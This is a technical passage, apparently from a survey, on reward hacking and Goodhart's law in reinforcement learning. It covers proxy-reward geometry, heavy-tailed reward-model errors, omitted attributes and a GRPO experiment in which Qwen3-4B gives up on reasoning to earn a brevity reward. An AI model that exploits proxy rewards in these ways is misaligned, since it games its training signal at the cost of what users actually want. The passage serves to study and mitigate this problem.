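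Suppose training follows steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, the path runs straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is below 90 degrees, the true return rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and must turn to follow it, in the direction along the face that still raises proxy return fastest. That direction may lower the true return.

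A proxy and a true reward can form a hackable pair without the true return falling during optimization of the proxy. With the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1], steepest ascent on the proxy from the coin-tossing robot raises the probabilities for the attic and the bedroom to 1 and leaves the kitchen's at one half. The true return rises from 1.5 to 2.5 without ever dropping.

The true reward can fall in an example with just two rooms, the attic and the bedroom. Someone who works nights is asleep in the bedroom. The designer's proxy is [3, 1], but the true reward is [3, −1] because cleaning the bedroom wakes the sleeper. The polytope is now a square.

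| Point on the path | P(clean attic) | P(clean bedroom) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| path meets the face | 1.00 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| proxy optimum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

At first the robot gains three units of attic cleaning for each unit of bedroom cleaning, which raises both the true and the proxy return. Once it always cleans the attic, it can raise the proxy return only by waking the sleeper more often.

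The two rewards are about 37 degrees apart, and the proxy is about 18 degrees from the perpendicular to the face. Karwowski and colleagues show that the true return can fall along a face only if the first angle is larger than the second. This condition doesn't guarantee a fall. The true reward [1, 3] is 53 degrees from the proxy, but it lies on the other side of the proxy, so cleaning the bedroom more often still raises the true return.

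Each turn in the path also makes the true reward more likely to fall. Under steepest ascent, each new segment yields less proxy return per unit of distance than the one before, so the path points further from the proxy's direction after each turn.

### How often the fall appears

To measure the fall, Karwowski and colleagues rescale true returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The *normalized drop height* is the highest true return during optimization minus the final return. In the bedroom example, the return peaks at 0.83 and ends at 0.75, a drop of 0.08.

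"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" looks for drops in the true return in grid worlds, trees and randomly generated environments. For each environment, the paper draws two random rewards, uses one as the true reward, and makes ten proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. It then optimizes each proxy at increasing strength. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 runs. Drops tended to be larger and begin earlier when the proxy was further from the true reward. They were also larger when the agent gave more weight to later rewards, but the number of states made no significant difference.

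The 19.3 percent figure depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for proxies that people design. The drops were also small on average. In the paper's follow-up experiments, the trend lines mostly show a mean drop of 1 to 3 percent of the range between the worst and best policies.

### Stopping early

If a designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, they can stop before any possible true reward starts to fall. Consider a step from policy A to policy B. Some reward within θ of the proxy gets worse along this step exactly when

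(J̃(B) − J̃(A)) / ‖F^B − F^A‖ < sin θ · ‖R̃‖,

where J̃ is the proxy return and ‖R̃‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, again without the irrelevant part. The proof is short. A reward gets worse along a step if it points more than 90 degrees away from it. Within the permitted cone of rewards, the one furthest from the step is at an angle of θ plus the angle between the proxy and the step. This sum exceeds 90 degrees exactly when the inequality holds.

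The rule is to stop at the first step that satisfies the inequality. If the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does under steepest ascent, that step has the best worst-case true return on the path. In the bedroom example with θ = 37 degrees, sin θ is 0.6. Proxy return rises at the maximum rate along the first segment and at 0.32 of that rate along the second. The robot therefore stops at the face, where the true return peaks at 2.33.

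Because the rule is cautious, it can stop the robot too early. If the true reward were [3, 2], which is also within 37 degrees of the proxy, the robot would stop at a true return of 4.33 when it could have continued to 5. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The loss was lowest in the random environments, where the median loss was close to zero, and highest in grid worlds with a cliff.

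The designer also has to know θ. The paper suggests estimating it from the amount of training data or from an expensive evaluation such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the true return can fall as far as it would without the rule.

Real training doesn't follow steepest ascent exactly, but true reward can also rise and then fall under other methods. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) calculated how a policy with three actions changes under several standard update rules. One action earns nothing, one usually earns a reward for correctness, and one always earns a reward for brevity. The proxy, the sum of the two rewards, is slightly higher for the brief action, while the true reward depends mostly on correctness. At first, probability moves from the useless action mostly to the correct one, and true reward rises. Probability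 then moves from the correct action to the brief one, and true reward falls.

### Rare errors that are too large

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward of an answer as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They ask whether a KL penalty keeps optimization from exploiting X. The answer depends on how quickly the probability of extreme values shrinks. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, that is, if

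e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Their theorem states that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of answers that score above t to c/t. These answers score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

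(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) ).

For a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so this expression approaches zero as t increases. The table shows the divergence for c = 10 under a power law, P(U > t) = t⁻³, and an exponential, P(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, power law | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
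| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the policy gains about 15 points of proxy reward at almost no KL divergence by producing a vastly overrated answer once in 100,000 times. With the exponential, it gains about 10 points, and no policy can gain that much with a KL divergence below 7.6.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can't move far when KL divergence is small. So if V is light-tailed and the errors make U heavy-tailed, proxy reward can grow without limit while the average true reward stays close to the base policy's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, whereas *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* reserves the word for results worse than having no agent.

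### A rise and fall from the tail alone

The theorem shows that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. A simpler model of optimization, in which the system picks a random answer whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, shows how the average true reward changes as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that it returns to its base level if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavy tail. If the tail is instead light enough and the true reward is unbounded, it grows without limit.

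In the following example, V has a standard normal distribution. In the heavy-tailed case, the proxy is exactly right for 99 percent of answers, and the errors in the rest follow the power law P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1. In the light-tailed case, the error for every answer has a standard normal distribution.

| Minimum proxy reward | Average true reward, rare heavy-tailed errors | Average true reward, normal errors |
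|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.21 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 5.10 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 50.01 |

The proxy that is usually exact does better at first than the one with normally distributed errors. But a true reward of 10 is so improbable that nearly every score above 10 that it gives includes a large error. With the other proxy, an extreme score usually comes half from error and half from real quality.

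Independence matters as much as the tail. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and the error is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero for every value of V. Yet nearly all answers with extreme proxy scores are mediocre answers with a large error, so a higher threshold doesn't make the average true reward grow without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because among the mediocre answers the better ones need slightly smaller errors.)

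### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The score distributions looked roughly normal, except for Starling's on random sequences, which was ambiguous.

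Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the Llama model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search therefore found no way to raise the reward much at a small KL divergence, but the researchers note that it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. They also measured the tail of U and inferred that the error is probably light-tailed as well.

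If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed error can't explain why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and true reward aren't independent, because answers with high error may have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Later results on KL penalties also fit the light-tailed case better. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, a 2025 paper, studies reward models designed to underrate unfamiliar answers. A KL penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary proxy, but with the pessimistic one, training did better without the penalty and moved far from the base policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* penalizes only tokens that the reward model's training data don't support, and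 its gold reward kept rising at KL divergences where ordinary KL penalties had failed. Whether moving far from the base policy is harmful therefore depends on whether the proxy is wrong about the answers found there.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. The order-2 divergence equals log(1 + χ²), which connects it to the chi-squared penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. In the power-law table above, the order-2 divergence rises from 9.2 to 11.5 to 18.4 while KL shrinks towards zero, so it heavily penalizes an exploit that KL barely penalizes.

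Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps proxy reward finite for a class of heavy tails somewhat lighter than power laws. They also show that best-of-n sampling avoids the worst case, since its reward grows only like a power of log n. In their experiments, they made rewards artificially heavy-tailed or attacked the reward model with chosen tokens. Higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. These results support the theory about heavy tails but don't show that ordinary reward models have them.

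A designer could also cap the reward, which makes a heavy tail impossible. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can misrepresent the goal. For example, capped rewards would give a trading agent no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) also links losses under best-of-n to the proxy's tail, but it uses "heavy" differently. It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to 1.

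### Angle and tail measure different things

In both accounts, the early gains in proxy reward come partly from real improvements, and the later ones come mostly from errors in the proxy. The accounts differ on whether staying close to the starting point helps. In the polytope, a policy near its starting point can lose only a little true return, and the designer can stop at the first turn that could lower it. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can be almost identical to the base policy and still get nearly all its proxy reward from errors. But the true return only loses its gains in the heavy-tailed model, while in the polytope it can end up below where it started.

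The angle does not depend on how often the base policy reaches each state and action, but the tail of the error distribution does. A huge error on one answer can bring the angle close to 90 degrees, but whether a policy can exploit that error while staying close to the base policy depends on how often the base policy gives that answer.

Neither measure fully captures the effect of training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that, under policy gradient methods, an answer whose proxy reward is below the policy's initial average generally doesn't become more likely. Lowering the proxy reward of a bad answer that is already below this average can therefore increase the angle between the proxy and true rewards while doing little harm.

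### What each account needs from the true reward

The polytope account depends only on the direction of the true reward, not its scale. The stopping rule doesn't require one particular direction either, because its guarantee covers every reward within θ of the proxy at once. If everyone in the house has a reward within θ of the proxy, stopping in time protects each of them. But the more they disagree, the sooner training has to stop. If two people's rewards are 60 degrees apart, any proxy is at least 30 degrees from one of them, so the rule stops training by the time proxy return is growing at less than half its maximum rate.

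Kwa and colleagues make a stronger assumption, because they subtract the true reward from the proxy to get the error. Each answer must have a single true value on the same scale as its proxy score. If people disagree about that value, the same proxy score has a different error for each of them.

The negative result still holds after this change. If the proxy is heavy-tailed and each person's reward is light-tailed, the argument applies to each person separately, and some policies have enormous proxy reward but give nobody a noticeable gain. The positive result is more fragile because it requires the error to be independent of the true reward. Suppose the proxy equals one resident's reward plus independent, light-tailed noise, and a second resident's reward is unrelated to both. Weakening the KL penalty then raises the first resident's average reward without limit but leaves the second's unchanged.

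## Several rewards combined into one training signal

Developers who want several things from a system often give each goal its own reward and add the rewards up. A chatbot might earn one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. The total is still a proxy, and the papers in this section judge it by one true reward. The total can favour the wrong behaviour because the developer left out something people value, or even when every part is worth having.

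### Omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes that a person values. The person's utility U rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. A robot receives a proxy that contains only some of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

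The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, so the true utility U is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first.

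| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises and then falls below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

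In this example the loss is limited, because pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources again. Two conditions make the loss unlimited:

- For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under the first condition, for any utility level u, however low, fully optimizing the proxy will push utility to u or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among the acceptable states, which are those with utility of at least u. The robot can still increase the proxy value by lowering the omitted attribute further and using the resources elsewhere, so a robot that fully optimizes the proxy must leave the acceptable states.

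An example with two attributes, s₁ and s₂, illustrates the first condition. Their sum can be at most 0, and the proxy includes only s₁. If utility is the sum, the robot can move from (0, 0) to (10, −10) and continue indefinitely without losing utility. The allowed states with utility of at least 0 form an infinite line, so the condition fails. If utility is instead −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), each further unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before, and the same move lowers utility from −2 to about −22,026.

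This conclusion is stronger than the near-triviality theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which shows only that some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. It also needs more assumptions: scarce resources and a robot that fully optimizes the proxy. It doesn't apply to the cleaning robot. The probability of cleaning the kitchen can't fall below zero, so leaving out a kitchen worth 1 can lower the true return by at most 1.

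Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals while the utility function stays the same. If the robot may raise the proxy by any means, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee, because it might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for those in the proxy. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility it adds per unit of resources. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, any small enough improvement in the proxy also raises true utility.

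In the recommendation example, the sensitivities start at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the designer's proxy is the right one at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the robot. Here, that is also the point of highest utility, but in general the guarantee can stop holding before that point. A robot that can also hold omitted attributes constant will reach an optimum if each new proxy combines the most and the least sensitive attributes. But the person has to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those the proxy omits.

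### More valued dimensions than evaluated ones

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that every optimized AI system neglects whatever its evaluation doesn't cover. They adapt an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in which employees neglect the tasks that their employer can't measure. An output has N quality dimensions, such as accuracy and politeness, and the evaluation covers K of them, with K smaller than N. The true objective adds up the qualities qᵢ with positive weights wᵢ. The system divides a fixed amount of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each, and behaves as if the weights were

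λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for evaluated dimensions and (1 − λ)wᵢ for the others.

Here rᵢ is the evaluator's weight, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives behaviour instead of the true objective.

Suppose three dimensions are equally important, the evaluation covers two of them with the correct weight of 1, λ is 0.5, and quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort put into it. The system then acts on the weights 1, 1 and 0.5. It puts 44 percent of its effort into each evaluated dimension and 11 percent into the third, although an equal split would be best. The true objective is then about 4 percent below its maximum.

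Wang and Huang prove that a system never puts more effort into unevaluated dimensions than it would under the true objective. They also claim that the system always does strictly worse than the best allocation, whatever the training method or form of evaluation. They say that no alignment researcher should deny their axioms, but the claim is too broad.

The allocation doesn't change if the evaluation covers nothing, because all weights shrink by the same factor. It also doesn't change if the best plan already puts all effort into the evaluated dimensions, which can happen when the first unit of effort has only a finite benefit.

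A bigger problem is how Wang and Huang treat a single overall score. They count it as covering one dimension and conclude that it loses the most information. But a single score equal to the true objective would cause no distortion. A return is also one number, and a proxy that ranks all policies correctly leaves nothing to exploit. Wang and Huang's formula for the weights assumes that an evaluator covers some dimensions and omits others completely. The distortion comes from the omitted dimensions, and an evaluator can give fewer scores than there are dimensions without omitting any.

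The paper also predicts that hacking gets worse without limit as systems gain more tools. Every pair of tools can interact, so the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets probably grow more slowly. The share of dimensions covered by the evaluation then approaches zero. This falling share follows from the paper's assumptions, but the unlimited worsening doesn't. In the example above, with more dimensions and the same weights, the relative loss peaks at 5.7 percent, when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions. It is only 0.5 percent when the evaluation covers one in a hundred, because nearly all dimensions are then neglected equally.

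Wang and Huang propose predicting hacking with a *distortion index*, the weight the system acts on divided by the true weight. They claim that an evaluated dimension with an index above 1 gets too much effort. This prediction fails when another dimension has a much higher index. Suppose the evaluator's weights in the three-dimension example are 10 and 1.1. The second dimension has an index of 1.05 but receives only about 3.5 percent of the effort, because nearly all of it goes to the first. The index is useful for comparing equally important dimensions, but not for comparing the effort on one dimension with its ideal level.

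### When every part is worth having

Li and colleagues study a failure that can occur even when the reward for the main goal is part of the sum. They call a combined reward *multi-reward hacked* if, for every policy π_f that is optimal for it, some other policy π satisfies

J_f(π_f) > J_f(π) and J\*(π_f) < J\*(π),

where J_f is the return under the combined reward and J\* the return under the true one. This is a hackable pair with an extra requirement, that the policy at the top of the proxy's ranking takes part in the reversal. The robot's proxy [1, 1, 1] and true reward [1, 1.5, 3] are a hackable pair, but cleaning the whole house is best under both, so the proxy doesn't meet the new definition.

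The main analysis uses the three-action model behind the rise and fall described in the last section. The model has a primary reward for correctness and an auxiliary reward for brevity, each either 0 or 1. One action earns neither reward. The brief action always earns the brevity reward and is also correct with probability η, the *compatibility* of the two rewards. The careful action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it is not brief and is correct with probability ρ, the *success rate*. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the probabilities are as follows.

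| Outcome | Brief action | Careful action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correct only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Brief only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| Average sum of the two rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The brief action wins under the sum because it never comes away with nothing.

The theorem concerns *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common training method for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. A combined reward is *symmetric* if swapping the two rewards doesn't change it, as with a plain sum. Li and colleagues prove that the probability of the brief action approaches 1 if η and ρ are both below 1 and the combined reward is symmetric, higher for one success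 than for none, and never lower for two than for one. The result holds for any starting policy that gives all three actions positive probability.

The proof pairs up the outcomes of the two actions. When both actions earn both rewards, they tie. In the remaining cases, the brief action always gets the value of one success, while the careful action gets that value with probability ρ and nothing otherwise. The brief action therefore never does worse in a pair and sometimes does better. An answer's advantage can't fall when its own reward rises, so the brief action also has the higher average advantage.

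The brief action may not take over immediately, because common actions get larger updates. If the careful action starts out far more common, it can extend its lead for a while, mostly by taking probability from the action that earns nothing. But once that action has almost disappeared, the advantages of the other two must average about zero. The brief action then has a positive advantage and the careful action a negative one, so the brief action takes over.

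The theorem covers average updates, without sampling noise, and describes only where training ends, not how long it takes. From one starting point with ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the brief action needs about 10,000 updates to reach a probability of 0.99. From another, with ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, it needs a million. The result also assumes that brevity is easier to achieve than correctness. If the brief action often missed the brevity target, the careful action could have the higher average, and training would favor it instead.

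### Experiments with correctness and brevity

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. The primary reward was for a correct final result, and the auxiliary reward was for an answer shorter than 200 tokens. They then measured pass@4, the share of 1,498 new problems for which at least one of four sampled answers was correct.

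| Training signal | pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Share correct and brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Sum of both rewards | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Normalized (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Constrained (Lagrangian) | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 |
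| Pareto-guided (PG-OT) | 0.203 | 9 | 0.194 |
| Gated rule | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

Under every combined rule except the gated one, the model stopped working through the problems and just stated a number.

Lowering the weight on brevity didn't help here, because GRPO can cancel the weight. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one is brief. The brief answer's advantage is √7 (about 2.65) whether the reward for brevity is 0.1 or 0.5, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales with that reward. Such groups are common on hard problems.

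*Normalization* gives each reward the same influence by standardizing it separately within a group before the rewards are added. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes this method for cases where training improves one objective but worsens the others, and reports better results than GRPO in bandit problems, machine translation and instruction following. In the three-action model with ρ = 0.9, training from the same starting point led to the brief action at η = 0.1 but stayed with the careful one at η = 0.2. With Qwen3-4B, normalization did no better than the plain sum of the rewards.

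The *constrained* method was a version of Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback. It adds a reward for brevity, whose weight rises while fewer than half of the answers are brief and falls once more than half are. Within about twenty updates of passing the halfway point, the weight dropped to zero and training continued on correctness alone, but the model kept giving nine-token answers. The theorem can't explain this, because brevity was no longer rewarded. A likely reason is that the model no longer produced any long solutions for training to reinforce.

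Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a *Pareto-guided* method for image generation in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They argue that a single target for a summed reward encourages hacking because the highest achievable score differs from prompt to prompt. For each prompt, they instead collect the outputs that no other output beats on one reward without losing on another, and move the remaining outputs towards these. They report that human judges preferred their images in almost 80 percent of comparisons.

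Li and colleagues tested only a simplified version of Ba and colleagues' method that scores each answer by its distance from the best outputs in its group. If no answer in the group is both correct and brief, a wrong brief answer and a correct long one get the same score. The test also left out the sets of outputs collected in advance and the removal of unreliable reward models, so the results provide little evidence about the full method.

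Taking the smaller of the two rewards gives nothing for a brief wrong answer, yet the result was just as bad. The average reward under this rule is the share of answers that are both correct and brief. The model trained on it scored only 0.205, while the model trained with the gated rule scored 0.332 on the same measure. So this training run got stuck at a policy that was poor even by its own reward, which is a different problem from a sum that ranks the wrong policy first.

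The *gated rule* rewards brevity only if the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct brief answer 1. Li and colleagues prove that in their model this rule leads to the careful action whenever ρ is above zero and η is below 1. To decide which reward should act as the gate, they first train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the model less from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. For Qwen3-4B, the divergence was 1.01 for correctness and 4.18 for brevity. They reason that shortcuts are usually behaviours the base model almost never shows. The test picked correctness in every setting, but the researchers acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches what people want.

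The collapse did not happen in every setting. On two Llama models with a limit of 128 tokens, the constrained method kept more than 60 percent of single answers correct, and some of the other rules led to short but real reasoning. Training on correctness alone reached 77 percent in that setting, compared with 66 and 63 percent for the gated rule. With a Qwen model of 30 billion parameters, training on the sum reached 58 percent, compared with 71 percent for correctness alone.

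### The verdict depends on the assumed true reward

These results look like failures to anyone who cares mainly about correctness. Li and colleagues also calculate when the brief action counts as hacking if the true reward is a weighted sum with weight w_P on correctness and a smaller weight w_A on brevity. The careful action's true return exceeds the brief action's by

(1 − η)(ρw_P − w_A),

so the sum is hacked exactly when ρw_P is greater than w_A. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the brief action scores 0.19 and the careful one 0.83. The other rows of the table, and the verdicts on the gated rule, are arithmetic from the same model.

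| True reward | Brief action | Careful action | Is the sum hacked? | Is the gated rule hacked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.10 | 0.91 | yes | no |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.19 | 0.83 | yes | no |
| 0.52 × correctness + 0.48 × brevity | 0.532 | 0.521 | no | yes |
| 1 if correct and brief, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | no | no |

In the third row, correctness still matters more than brevity, but the sum leads to the better action and the gated rule to the worse one. By the paper's own definition, the remedy, the gated rule, is therefore the hacked reward. The difference is only about 0.01, but the definition classifies a reward as hacked or not, however small the difference. The result switches at a weight of about 0.526 on correctness.

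The measured results have a similar switching point. Of single answers from the Qwen3-4B model trained on the sum, 20.7 percent were correct and all were brief. Of those from the model trained on the gated rule, 43.8 percent were correct and 70.5 percent were brief. If the true reward is a weighted average of the correctness and brevity rates, the gated model is better only when correctness has a weight above about 0.56.

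Whether the model trained on the sum hacked its reward also depends on the baseline. Its pass@4 was 0.220, compared with 0.076 for the base model. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires optimization to leave the true return below the base policy's, so this model didn't hack its reward, even if only correctness counts. In another experiment, where any negative final answer earned the auxiliary reward, training on the sum lowered pass@4 to 0.041, which is a loss against either baseline.

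Whether a reward counts as hacked also depends on which policies the definition covers. Li and colleagues state their definition for all possible policies, including one that immediately gives the correct result in a few tokens. That policy earns both rewards on every problem, so it is optimal under the sum and under any true reward that never falls when an answer becomes correct or brief. Taken literally, the definition therefore doesn't count the sum of correctness and brevity as hacked in these experiments. It does count the sum as hacked in the three-action model, because no action there is reliably both correct and brief. Applying the definition to a real language model would require restricting it to the policies that the model can learn, and nobody knows that set in advance.

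## Hacking defined against a set of reference rewards

Suppose two people live in the robot's house. Anna cares about the attic and the bedroom, and Ben cares about the bedroom and the kitchen, so their rewards are R₁ = [1, 1, 0] and R₂ = [0, 1, 1]. With two true rewards, we can't ask whether a proxy agrees with "the" true reward. In general, let R₁ to R_k be reference rewards with returns J₁ to J_k, and let J̃ be the proxy return.

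The mathematics is the same whether the reference rewards belong to different people, belong to one person with several goals, or are candidates for a single true reward that the designer doesn't know.

### Five definitions

With one reference, a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the reference return. With several, we also have to say whose return must fall. A proxy can be:

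- *hackable against some reference*, if it forms a hackable pair with at least one R_i;
- *hackable against every reference*, if it forms a hackable pair with each R_i, possibly through different changes of policy;
- *hackable against a weighted sum*, if it forms a hackable pair with w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k, for fixed non-negative weights that are not all zero;
- *hackable against the worst-off reference*, if some change raises J̃ and lowers the smallest of J₁ to J_k;
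- *Pareto-hackable*, if a single change raises J̃ and lowers all of J₁ to J_k.

The last name, Pareto-hackable, is a working label. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it helps somebody and harms nobody. A Pareto-hackable proxy rewards a change that lowers the return under every reference reward. Such a proxy also meets the other four definitions, because the change also lowers the smallest return and every weighted sum of the returns.

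The table applies the definitions to four proxies, with all stochastic policies allowed. The weighted sum gives Anna and Ben equal weight.

| Proxy | Some reference | Every reference | Sum [1, 2, 1] | Worst-off | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 1] | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| [1, 1, 0] | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| [1, 1, 1] | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| [1, 0, 0] | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

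The proxy [1, 2, 1] is the sum of the two references, yet it is hackable against each of them. If the robot switches from cleaning the attic half the time to always cleaning the kitchen, the proxy return rises from 0.5 to 1 and Anna's return falls from 0.5 to 0. The mirror-image change lowers Ben's return, but no change that raises the sum can lower both returns.

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is Pareto-hackable. Always cleaning the bedroom gives a proxy return of 0 and a return of 1 for both residents. Cleaning the attic half the time instead raises the proxy return to 0.5 but lowers Anna's return to 0.5 and Ben's to 0.

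These examples work only if the robot's plans can include probabilities. On its eight deterministic plans, [1, 2, 1] is unhackable with respect to both references, as Skalse and colleagues' test for sets of rooms confirms. No proxy with non-negative room rewards is Pareto-hackable on those plans either, because both residents lose only if the robot drops rooms without adding any.

### Published relatives

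When the true reward is a weighted sum of the parts, Li and colleagues' definition of multi-reward hacking is a stricter form of the weighted-sum definition.

The idea closest to a Pareto-hackable proxy comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of many people. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle for a chatbot, such as helpfulness or low toxicity, as a voter who compares answers. They represent each voter as a direction in a fixed space of text features. They credit Ge and colleagues (2024) with showing that the linear reward model that best fits the voters' comparisons can score one answer above another that is both more helpful and less toxic. A policy that always gives the worse answer then has a higher proxy return, but a lower return under every principle, than a policy that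 always gives the better one.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls the violated condition *unanimity*, which means that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the learned reward should score the preferred answer higher. The same parameters score all answers, so fitting some comparisons better can change the order of other answers.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar idea into the collection of feedback. An expert who compares two runs may prefer either one, call them equivalent, or call them incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. The resulting ranking is a partial order, which contains a clear preference only if one run is better on every objective. A Pareto-hackable proxy reverses at least one of these clear preferences.

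Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model to these four labels. In their model, "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences on the separate objectives spread further apart. The extra label makes the model harder to fit. They prove that if a model handles large and small differences sensibly, its loss cannot be convex in those differences, so fitting it no longer comes with the usual guarantee of finding the best fit.

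*Tiered Reward* (2022) judges a reward only by the policy it induces. It calls the reward *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates that one, meaning beats it on one count without losing on another. In a grid world with a goal and a patch of lava, 90.5 percent of 1,000 sampled rewards induced a dominated policy, even though every reward ranked lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal.

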